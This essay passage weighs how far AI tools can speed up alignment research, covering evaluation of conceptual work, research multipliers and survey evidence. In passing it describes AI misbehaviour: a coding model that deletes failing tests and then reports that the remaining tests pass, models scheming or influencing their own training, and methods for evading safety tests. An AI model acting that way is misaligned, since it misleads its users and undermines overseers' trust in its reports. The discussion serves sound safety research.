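This score goes wrong in some obvious cases. A model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure scores 100%. A model that corrects itself when a user presents good evidence loses points. A coding model that deletes the failing tests and then truthfully reports that all remaining tests pass loses no points, although it has misled its user. The researchers would have to measure whether the coding model chose its words to create a false belief. They would need evidence of what the consistent liar believes beyond its own statements, perhaps from a probe. They would then have to find out whether the probe detects what the model believes or what most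 people would call true.

Tools could do much of this work, such as writing the questions, comparing the replies and suggesting further counterexamples. The researchers would still have to decide when the definition was good enough to support the claim that the model is honest.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, divides fuzzy tasks by how well people can judge the results. Writing the code that computes the honesty score is a crisp task. Deciding whether two replies give the same answer is fuzzy, but people do it reliably, just as they can recognise a bus in a photograph. Deciding what a score of 95% implies about a more capable model is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can use human ratings to train a system to recognise buses,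 but a system trained that way to interpret honesty scores would learn the raters' mistakes.

Empirical research also includes tasks that are hard to supervise, so a laboratory that postponed all conceptual research would still face some work that is hard to split into narrow tasks. For example, automated red teaming uses one AI system to attack another and find its faults. Although this looks well defined, someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did in it.

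### No answer to train on

Carlsmith emphasizes evaluation because developers can train a system directly on any signal that separates good work from bad, or use that signal to compare versions and keep the better one. Without such a signal, they may end up with a system that caters to the evaluators' biases, one that cheats, or one whose output they don't know how to assess.

People have a poor record of evaluating conceptual work, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. They can partly make up for this by considering who did the work, since they usually have reason to think a colleague was trying to get things right. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented so much detail. A superintelligence could invent any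 amount of detail, so the same story from it would be weak evidence. Even a language model with no goals causes a milder version of this problem, since it easily produces fluent and consistent detail.

In a later essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues that philosophy may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, so people can practise on old ones. They can also test safety arguments on systems that would do little harm if the arguments failed. Philosophers get no such feedback, and even their consensus may be mistaken. Some questions about honesty may have no objectively correct answer, such as whether an AI system that talks to millions of people is dishonest when it tactfully leaves something out. People may still care a great deal which answer the system adopts.

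The best reply is that developers can recognise good work without knowing the truth. Analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as a novel argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion. Feedback could also be quicker than in the sciences, because it doesn't depend on experiments. In 2025, Carlsmith's personal impression was that leading models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. The standard may also be lower than it seems. A system that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour will meet fewer strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible, so its concept of honesty can be less exact.

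As with activation oracles, this reply is more convincing when the system's output is a criticism than when it is a reassurance, because a philosopher can recognise a good counterexample to a definition of honesty within minutes.

### The definition as the bottleneck

Theorists who spend most of their effort finding the right operationalisation say that the tools people offer them usually speed up something else. They already have more random ideas than they need, so a program that generates them does not help. A better programming environment speeds up coding an experiment, which takes hours or days, but working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. A theorem prover can show that a definition does not lead to the desired theorem, but not how close the definition came. A language model trained to suggest operationalisations would target the right step, but if the people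 who chose its training examples could not recognise a good operationalisation, it would learn to produce definitions that suit one case and fail on the next.

One problem with programs that suggest random ideas is that few of the ideas are likely to be useful. If a useful definition of honesty has to meet 20 independent requirements, and a random idea has an even chance of meeting each, only about one idea in a million will meet them all. The suggestions could plausibly still help by jolting a person out of a habitual line of thought, but the person would then do the real work, and the program would be a minor aid.

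A formal definition can also give a false sense of progress. adamShimi warns that formalisations look much more serious than the vague intuitions behind them, although their purpose is to clarify those intuitions. Judea Pearl's theory of causation is a celebrated example of turning a philosophical concept into mathematics, but later work at MIRI argued that some of its assumptions were unwarranted.

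The most promising objection is that finding an operationalisation depends partly on knowing what mathematics already exists. The developers of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, rederived some results that mathematicians already knew under the name of imprecise probability. They could have learned this from a question-answering system with a wide knowledge of mathematics. A researcher could describe to such a system what a definition of misleading speech has to do and ask which known structures come closest. The answer might be signalling games, which economists use to study people who choose messages for their effect on the listener. This is a bounded question, and the researcher can test the answer on the case of the coding model that deleted its failing tests. The method helps only with concepts for which someone has already developed suitable mathematics,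 and the researcher still has to state the requirements.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Some sources report that nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and others report about 10. The shorter figure probably comes from measuring how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells and assuming that reabsorption removes it. If most of the chemical drifts away instead, the experimenters measured the wrong process. Someone who only repeated the experiments would confirm both figures and might conclude that results vary with the method. To notice the assumption, a reader has to know how the chemicals move as well as how the measurement works.

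The honesty score depends on a similar assumption, that a model's neutral answers reveal its beliefs. The Qwen models that deny politically sensitive events in China would probably do so with or without pressure, so they would score well on those questions. A narrow system built to compare replies could not detect this problem, because doing so requires knowing how the company trained its models.

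This is a good argument against narrow systems, but a much weaker one against broad systems without goals. Someone could give a language model the description of a study and ask what assumptions the researchers' interpretation of the measurement depends on. That is a bounded question, although answering it well may take knowledge of several fields. An experiment can often test an assumption once it has been stated. For example, if drift explains the 1-millisecond figure, a drug that blocks reabsorption should hardly change it. The neurotransmitter dispute is therefore normal science on Carlsmith's definition, even though resolving it takes conceptual thinking. Companies that want to automate biology or capabilities research will need systems that can do such thinking, and Carlsmith expects some of their methods to carry over to alignment.

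Sceptics answer that people can check each item on a list of assumptions but not whether the list is complete. Rewarding a system for each flaw that people confirm would also favour flaws that are easy to confirm, whether or not they are important.

A researcher could respond by asking for very long lists and accepting that most items will be wrong, as the contributor to Ought's collection suggested. Suppose a system lists 2,000 hidden assumptions, one of which is a serious error. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a month of work. That would be worthwhile if the error would otherwise set a research group back several years. However, a reader who wrongly accepted only 2% of the false suggestions would finish the month with 40 false errors and at most one real one. The team could sort them out if each suggestion led to a quick experiment, but in purely conceptual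 research it would have to argue about all of them, up to 41 in total.

### Evidence that shares its errors

Before a laboratory releases a new model, someone has to combine everything known about it into one judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. They define it as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. The laboratory cannot safely check this estimate by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so it has to rely on indirect evidence.

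Suppose the laboratory starts with a 20% estimate that the model is scheming. It then carries out ten studies, and each gives a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the studies' errors are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, which leaves a probability of about 0.024%. But suppose all ten studies treat neutral answers as beliefs. If there is a 10% chance that this is a mistake for the new model, and the studies are worthless if it is, the probability of scheming is

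$$0.9\times 0.00024+0.1\times 0.2\approx 0.02,$$

assuming that the results do not change the 10%. This is about 80 times the first estimate, and ten more studies of the same kind would hardly lower it.

Dividing the assessment into ten questions about ten studies would hide this problem. The laboratory could answer every question correctly and still get the total badly wrong by treating the answers as independent. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at once.

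Science often recovers from such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Their mistake delayed progress, but a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the error. According to the 2025 post *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks poor AI-written work is more likely to lead to catastrophe than scheming is.

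Engineers have methods for combining dependent evidence, such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how each piece of evidence affects the others. A predictor like Scientist AI is also meant to consider all its records together, so a laboratory could ask it one bounded question about all ten studies. The calculation takes one line once someone has found the shared assumption and estimated how likely it is to be false, but those two steps are hard. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether models can predict sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known. They also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check.

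Their paper is about agents, but most of the sources of error it describes do not depend on agency. The table sorts these sources by the kind of researcher or system they affect.

| Source of error | People alone | Non-agentic system | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can measure alignment directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Studies share methods and assumptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes do not resemble human ones | No | Yes | Yes |
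| Many results come from one set of weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training favours work that reviewers approve of | Less strongly | If developers train it on human ratings | Usually |
| There is too much research to review | Sometimes | If code asks the questions | Yes |
| People cannot follow the argument | Rarely | Possibly | Possibly |
| The system chooses its own measures of success | No | No | Yes, in later stages |

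Only the last item is specific to agents. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start by improving measures that people chose and later to invent their own. A hidden flaw in such a measure would then affect all the research that used it. A laboratory that uses only non-agentic systems avoids this problem, but it can still get mistakes that reviewers do not expect. For example, a code generator without goals could make a mistake that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. In their scenario, an AI system saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the file name could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

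### Few examples to learn from

A system could learn to imitate good conceptual work if there were enough of it. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of what researchers want and few experts who can give feedback. adamShimi observed in 2021 that machine-learning conferences almost never published conceptual alignment research, while applied research had far more researchers, publications and prestige. Finished articles also leave out much of what a system would need to learn, such as the concrete example a theorist kept in mind while working through some mathematics, or the dozen definitions they discarded before settling on one.

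In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, wrote that he found language models useful for programming but useless for his own research, where they mostly agreed with him and repeated his points. This puzzled him, because both kinds of work involve translating ordinary language into a formal one. He suspected that scarce training data was part of the reason, but acknowledged that he might also be a better safety researcher than programmer, and so easier to help with code. His experience was mainly with models older than Claude 3, so it is poor evidence about current ones.

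Demski proposes pairing safety researchers with engineers who build tools for them. A researcher would mark a faulty passage in a model's answer and choose or write a correction. The system would then propose a change to the written principles that guide the model and show examples of how the model's behaviour would change, so the researcher could revise the principle before adopting it. This would give the model much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Demski wants the researchers to have their own approach to safety, separate from making language models useful, because a project to automate alignment research might otherwise be run without any idea of what that research is for.

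The pairing would also have a practical benefit, because people who have never done a kind of research often build tools for the wrong part of it. By one estimate, founders without laboratory experience are about a tenth as likely to build a really useful product for laboratory biologists. Others think the disadvantage is much smaller, since general-purpose tools such as Google Scholar help scientists in fields the tools' makers know little about.

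The best reason to doubt that scarcity of feedback is decisive is that a large pretrained model may need only a modest amount to learn a new skill. Demski thought this likely but had no firm figures, and he noticed that small amounts of training can have wide effects. After Anthropic taught Claude some facts about Constitutional AI, the method used to train it, Claude recommended Constitutional AI to Demski as the solution to almost any alignment problem. Demski therefore wanted tools that search for unintended effects of each correction.

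Detailed feedback still reflects what researchers approve of. When a task is hard to supervise, a model trained on this feedback could learn the researchers' blind spots and become better at persuading them. The risk is smallest when researchers correct plain errors, such as a false citation or a step that does not follow, and greatest when they reward the model for good judgement. Demski's proposal is therefore more likely to produce a good critic and assistant than a reliable judge of definitions.

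### Experiments on how to judge arguments

Carlsmith's main reply to the difficulty of evaluation is to study it experimentally. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people who missed them do better. They could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. To practise on forecasts, they could use events from after the model's training data ends, or build a simulated society and predict its future. All of these experiments have known answers, so narrow tools could help run and score them.

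A related method estimates how far good performance carries over from problems people can check to ones they cannot. Suppose people can check problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Researchers train a system at level 1 and measure how well it does at level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at level 3 after training it on levels 1 and 2.

Bowkis and colleagues consider similar experiments worth doing but doubt that the results will settle the matter. They give the example of training a system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to score, so developers might instead train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns what drives honest behaviour. Like any predictor of benchmark scores, it would inherit the tests' faults, so it might miss cases where a coding model misleads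 its user with a true statement.

They have a similar doubt about dividing a hard judgement into easier ones for people to check. Some parts will still be matters of judgement, such as how much researchers can learn about an ordinary model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Division still helps if people judge each part more reliably than the whole, which researchers can measure. The experiments with planted mistakes would be a good place to start, although they cover only the kinds of mistake someone knows how to plant.

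### Two research questions and two rejected papers

Part of this dispute is about whether AI systems can already do the open-ended part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central questions of two conference submissions, which were unpublished, so the agents could not find the original findings online. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers. They could judge the answers better than most reviewers because they had spent months on the same questions.

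Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days with $3,000 of model use, plus computing for its experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

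The agents started with hypotheses close to those of the original researchers, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible signals inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budgets for model use, although neither thought its paper was good enough.

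Both agents could ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A model that only answers questions could therefore already be useful as a critic, provided a person decides which criticisms matter. Since both papers deserved rejection, we cannot tell from this test whether the critic would have recognised a good one.

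Both questions are in empirical machine learning, so the study did not test conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. But it suggests that the hard-to-supervise parts of empirical research can make a project fail even when the engineering goes well. By contrast, the agents in the August 2026 study of misbehaviour worked toward benchmarks, and Anthropic concluded from their results that automating research on "well-characterized failures" might soon be practical.

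The evidence from two papers is limited, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. They did not test a researcher using the same model as a tool and making the choices the agents made badly.

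### How much conceptual work has to come first

Some alignment researchers think conceptual research is practically the only kind that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach an earlier goal without much conceptual research. That goal is an AI system that can safely do all kinds of alignment research as well as the best human experts. He compares this to building a system that can do physics, whose developers may not need to do much physics themselves. The developers of the alignment system would mainly need far more of the empirical research already under way. Someone would still have to combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe, but this might be little enough work for people to do without much AI help.

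If he is right, the premise about tasks that resist splitting holds for this first stage. Tools could speed up the experiments, and people could make the few judgements that are hard to split. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people would make those judgements well, because the judgements include weighing studies that share hidden assumptions. In that case, faster tools would produce more studies without making the final assessment much more reliable. The history of science supports their claim that experts can share a mistake for decades, but we can't tell from it how often alignment researchers will be wrong about systems they can examine and retrain.

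The premise becomes much harder to defend after the first stage. Carlsmith's plan hands the remaining conceptual research to the system that the first stage produces, and that system would need broad knowledge and good judgement. Narrow tools could help people build and test it but could not replace it.

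## How much such tools could speed up alignment research

The judgements people have to make themselves also limit how much time tools can save. Whether the total speed-up is large enough to matter therefore depends as much on how researchers spend their time as on how good the tools are.

### The research multiplier

Suppose a project takes time $T$ without a tool. If the tool affects a share $p$ of that time and makes the affected work $s$ times faster, the project takes $(1-p)T+pT/s$ with it. The research multiplier is the ratio of the two times:

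$$M=\frac{T}{(1-p)T+pT/s}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

$M$ stays below $1/(1-p)$ however large $s$ becomes. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, a 2022 call for task descriptions, uses an example in which 70% of alignment research is easy enough to automate and AI cannot help with the other 30%. Nobody has measured the real shares, but with these, a tool that did the easy part ten times faster would give a multiplier of 2.7, and one that did it instantly would give 3.3.

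Some theorists would gain much less from help with coding. If someone takes 30 days to choose an experiment and 2 days to code it, a perfect coding tool gives a multiplier of 32/30, or about 1.07. A tool that halved the time spent choosing would give 32/17, or about 1.88.

The same calculation works for several tools at once. In the hypothetical project below, only the speed-up for experiments comes from a measurement. Foster and colleagues found that a system that ranks candidate changes sped up experiments by a factor of 1.6.

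| Work | Days without tools | Speed-up | Days with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading earlier research | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Coding | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Running experiments | 25 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Whole project | 100 | 1.8 | 55.6 |

Making the reading and coding instantaneous would save another ten days, as would making the choosing and interpreting only 1.5 times faster.

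A cruder calculation multiplies the share of time spent on a task by the extra speed a tool provides. For a tool that codes 100 times faster in the 32-day project, this calculation gives a gain of about 620%, although the tool saves less than two days. Cunningham (2025) warns that this method overstates the gain when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

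John Wentworth estimated in 2023 that tools resembling a search engine could plausibly double the speed of research on the hard problems of alignment or, optimistically, increase it five to ten times. He expects a limit because people would still do most of the important thinking. He points out that Google's search engine is very useful but did not make research 100 times faster.

Under this formula, the optimistic figures are hard to reach. Even instantaneous tools would have to affect at least 50% of the project's time to double its speed, 80% for a fivefold gain, and 90% for a tenfold gain. The theorist who spends 30 of 32 days thinking can reach these figures only with tools that speed up the thinking. Wentworth would start with software that displays what good researchers keep track of in their heads, such as which constraints matter most in a complicated problem, to free more of their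 attention for the problem itself.

His estimates are informal and predate agents that can run experiments for days, but his reason still applies wherever a person makes the main choices. It is also hard to name a product that has tripled anyone's research output. People who think they have found one can check whether they would get as much done in three hours a day with it as in nine hours without it.

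### When people change how they work

The formula is exact only if the project consists of the same steps with and without the tool. In practice, people do more of the tasks that the tool speeds up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI halves the time per change, so the engineer makes eight changes in the same four hours. The original day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33, which is what the formula gives for $p=0.5$ and $s=2$. The new day's work, with eight changes, would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.5.

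The gain in value lies between the two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 1.41 times. When AI makes an initially slower kind of change five times faster, the research multiplier is 1.67, the gain in value is 2.24 and the comparison based on the new tasks gives 3. METR shows that, for anyone who knows how much AI helps with each task and divides their time to get the most value, the research multiplier is a lower bound on the gain in value and the comparison based on the new tasks exaggerates it.

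The exaggeration can be large when people take on tasks only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might have an agent build an elaborate data dashboard that would have taken a week to build by hand. The agent saves a week on the dashboard but adds little to the project.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because quick experiments can replace thought. The theorist spent 30 days choosing an experiment partly because each one took two days to code. If a tool cuts that to an hour, he could spend ten days narrowing the possibilities to 20 and then try them all in two and a half working days. The project would take 12.5 days instead of 32, a multiplier of 2.6, compared with the formula's maximum of 1.07 for a coding tool. Without the tool, 20 experiments would have taken 40 days, so it made sense to think for longer. The new method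 works only if the results show which of the 20 was worth doing.

Dan Braun described a similar possibility in his interpretability research in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. His team was developing a way to split a network's parameters into understandable parts. They trained small test networks under many settings, studied the measurements, and then adjusted the settings or the training objective. They had more than 20 training objectives to compare, so the number of combinations was very large. Braun thought a fleet of AI agents could each run this cycle a few times, leaving people to review the best results and suggest new directions. He estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tooling, with no improvement in the underlying models, could make the research three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier.

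Two months later, he cut the estimate for the same line of research to between 1.5 and 2 times. His team had moved from small test networks to real models, where a run took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the measurements had become harder to interpret. It was again worth thinking hard about which variant to try. Both figures are one researcher's guesses, but the change shows why nobody can assign a single value of $p$ to a whole field. A tool may help a great deal while researchers are trying a method on toy problems and much less when they apply it to the systems people care about.

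### What slows alignment researchers down

In March 2022, a group building AI tools for alignment researchers asked them how they worked. The 22 people who replied spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but individual habits differed widely. One spent 70% to 75% of their interpretability time coding and debugging, so a perfect coding tool could have made that work at most 3.3 to 4 times faster. Another spent half their time programming experiments, so such a tool could at most have doubled their speed. A third spent 60% of their time thinking alone, so tools that did everything else instantly would have made them only 1.67 times faster.

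Narrow tools could reduce some of the obstacles that respondents described. Coding a new idea was slow, and people had trouble finding relevant thoughts in their own notes or learning whether someone had already studied the same problem under another name. Other obstacles were central to conceptual work. Respondents struggled to turn intuitions into mathematics, to think of experiments that would advance a theory, and to know whether an idea was any good.

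Several researchers most valued the work that took them the least time. The person who spent half their time programming spent only 15% on developing ideas, but thought this probably had the greatest impact. Another spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas, but found it the most valuable thing they did. When asked about possible tools, many strongly liked the idea of an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers that would comment on drafts.

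Such a critic could help without making any step faster. If one project in three fails because of a flaw that a good critic would notice on the first day, a team that always caught such flaws could finish 1.5 times as many useful projects. The formula leaves out this gain because it covers only the time needed to complete a given project. The gain depends on how good the critic's judgement is, which is harder to measure than the speed of a coding tool.

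The survey was small, and its respondents judged tools in the era of GPT-3. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on about 125 alignment researchers, but was mainly about who they were and what they believed. The nearest recent evidence on tools comes from METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. Most were not alignment researchers. The median respondent reported completing tasks three times faster with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

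Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Seven survey respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

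Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, so the main bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which research directions matter. The formula predicts this shift as tools improve. In the invented project above, choosing and interpreting grew from 30% to 54% of the total time, although that work took no longer than before. Each further improvement in coding would then have less time left to save.

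### From more code to more releases

In software development, much of a gain on one step can disappear before the end of a project. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools made as many as 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use).

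The oldest of these tools, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types, so it is non-agentic. It increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. The other two generations are agents. Those that write and edit code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, and the others work alone on an assigned task. The overall figure of 30% therefore comes partly from agents, and the 10% for autocomplete is this study's closest estimate of the effect of a non-agentic tool. It probably understates what a current one could do, because autocomplete first became popular in 2022 with much weaker models.

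Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing code. Their estimate of how easily one can replace the other, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which means they are strong complements. For instance, suppose the two count equally and human effort stays fixed. At this elasticity, output is

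$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 q^{-3}+\tfrac12\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $q$ is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage, relative to the amount before AI. Doubling $q$ raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%.

The gains shrank further after release. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Extra alignment papers could similarly go unread, and a paper that nobody has time to check may contribute less than an unused app, because other researchers may build on its mistakes.

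Kwa (2026), in a note for METR that some of his colleagues disagree with, reaches a more optimistic conclusion from data about one company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and each doubling of code raises research output by the same percentage, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up important code less than routine code.

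He also argues against a strict bottleneck. If the other half of the work limited total output, researchers could use at most twice as much code, however fast they could write it. They wrote eight times as much, so he reasons that the extra code must have had some value. Even an elasticity of 0.3 would imply that coding had become about 114 times faster and now took only 3.5% of their time, which he finds implausible.

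This conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate, although the two figures measure somewhat different things. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so the amount of code they write is evidence of its value. The GitHub data include later stages, where releases have not risen in proportion to the extra code, so they are better evidence about bottlenecks in general. Anthropic's researchers may, however, use their code better than the average developer. Kwa accepts that people may write barely useful code because it is easy or fun. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, his estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

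The benefit of a new tool also depends on what people used before. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that coding agents increased monthly commits by 36% in projects that had not used AI before. In projects that already used AI-assisted code editors, the increase was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Code complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second, which may slow down later changes.

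The losses could be larger or smaller in alignment research than in software. A small experiment does not need the review and maintenance that a product needs, so more of the time saved on code might lead to faster results. But a researcher may not know whether an experiment measured honesty, whereas a developer can usually tell whether a program runs. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not carry over to other fields, since software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI.

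### Three meanings of "enough to matter"

A tool can be useful simply by making a project faster, which it does if it saves more time than people spend setting it up, checking its output and correcting its mistakes. This standard is easy to meet, and many existing tools probably meet it. A 7% saving is worth having if the tool costs almost nothing.

A tool could also make it possible to reach a result that would otherwise come too late. A modest tool available today can therefore be worth more than an excellent one that arrives near the deadline. Suppose a method for detecting hidden objectives needs six years of work at today's speed, but a laboratory will deploy a dangerous system in four. A tool that multiplied research speed by 1.5, starting now, would be just enough. If the tool arrived after three years, researchers would have one year to do three years of work, so the multiplier would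 have to be 3.

If alignment research would take six years, and five of those consist of thinking that no tool can speed up, then speeding up the rest cannot meet a four-year deadline. So someone can accept that AI tools help researchers every day and still expect them to make no difference to the outcome. Ought describes the disagreement similarly, since nearly everyone grants that AI can help a little.

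The strictest meaning is a gain relative to capabilities research, because faster capabilities research can bring the deadline forward. Let $M_a$ be the multiplier for alignment research and $M_c$ the multiplier for capabilities research. If progress in capabilities alone determines when the dangerous system arrives, four years shrink to $4/M_c$, and by then alignment researchers will have done

$$4\times\frac{M_a}{M_c}$$

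years of work at today's speed. If both multipliers are 1.8, they complete four years' worth, exactly as they would have without any tools. If $M_c$ is 2.5, they complete only 2.9. To finish six years of work they need $M_a$ to be 1.5 times as large as $M_c$. A law that fixed the date of deployment would break this link, and then $M_a$ alone would decide whether they finished.

### Tools that speed up both kinds of research

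OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. It offered this as a reason to build one, but the same system could also be used to make models more capable.

Capabilities research is better placed to use such tools because its results are easier to score, it has more published examples to train on, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to automate it. One informal forecast rated five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 for how readily AI could speed them up. The capabilities areas averaged 6.5 and the safety areas 5.2. Alignment theory came last at 4.0, mainly because of poor feedback and its dependence on insight. But evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored 5.9, above the 5.4 for improving pretraining algorithms. The scores combine the forecaster's judgement with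 those of several language models, so the forecast is more useful for its reasons than for its numbers.

A counterargument starts from computing power. Capabilities research needs a great deal of it, and a tool that saves researchers' time does not supply more chips. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research and development is roughly proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{computing power})^{0.45}.$$

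On this estimate, doubling every researcher's productivity would make capabilities research only 1.46 times as fast. Alignment theory needs hardly any computing power, so it would become twice as fast, a gain of about 1.37 times relative to capabilities research.

The counterargument fails for tools that mainly help with coding. Kwa's simplest estimate of the labour multiplier at Anthropic is 2.8, which would speed up capabilities research as a whole by a factor of about 1.77. The theorist who codes for 2 days in 32 would speed up by a factor of at most 1.07 if he kept working the same way. By the time capabilities research reached any given milestone, he would have done about 40% less work than if nobody had the tool. Empirical alignment research would fare better, as results from Anthropic's automated researchers suggest, at least for misbehaviour that benchmarks can measure.

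Long evaluations may also slow capabilities research more as systems improve. Developers who want to know whether a model can complete a month-long project may have to run it for much of a month or find a reliable substitute. Some safety researchers think their field can learn more from short tests. That seems right for finding jailbreaks, but less so for detecting misbehaviour that appears only after days of work.

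### Building selected tools early

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that general progress in AI will help both harmful and protective applications, but argue that people can change when particular applications arrive. They point out that a few months can matter when capabilities improve quickly. If a method that lets models evade safety tests would appear in May, and a tool that detects the evasion in July, bringing the tool forward by three months means developers could use it from April, before the evasion method appears. This could help even if the tool's long-run effect on the speed of research is small.

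One proposal is to prepare datasets, scoring methods, and scaffolds in advance, so that researchers can use a new model as soon as it is good enough. Researchers could save working notes and failed attempts as well as finished papers. Laboratories could also reserve computing power for selected applications. Much of this requires no agreement between competitors, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often does.

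Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the least room for such acceleration, perhaps only weeks or months, where companies already have a strong commercial incentive to build a tool. A charity that builds another general coding assistant would probably change little. There is more room to speed up tools that companies neglect, and some of these may help alignment more than capabilities. Ought gives the example of a system that checks philosophical reasoning about human values, which it contrasts with one that turns rough proposals into experimental code.

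The tools that would help alignment most relative to capabilities are often the hardest to train, because reliable scores and examples are scarce. Better scoring would make training easier, but it could also help capabilities researchers improve models' general reasoning. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this spillover but argue that a tool can still give its intended field a relative gain if most of its effect stays there. Their argument is strongest for specific tools with checkable results, such as one that finds planted flaws in safety tests, and weaker for a general research assistant.

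Even a general tool could speed up alignment research relative to capabilities research if safety researchers had better access to it. A laboratory could let its safety researchers use a new model a month before its capabilities researchers, or give them a larger share of the computing power that runs it. The people who conducted the 2022 survey similarly planned to keep most of their tools private so that alignment researchers would benefit first. A month's head start would help little with a project that takes years, but it could be enough to test the new model's safety before the laboratory uses it to build the next one.
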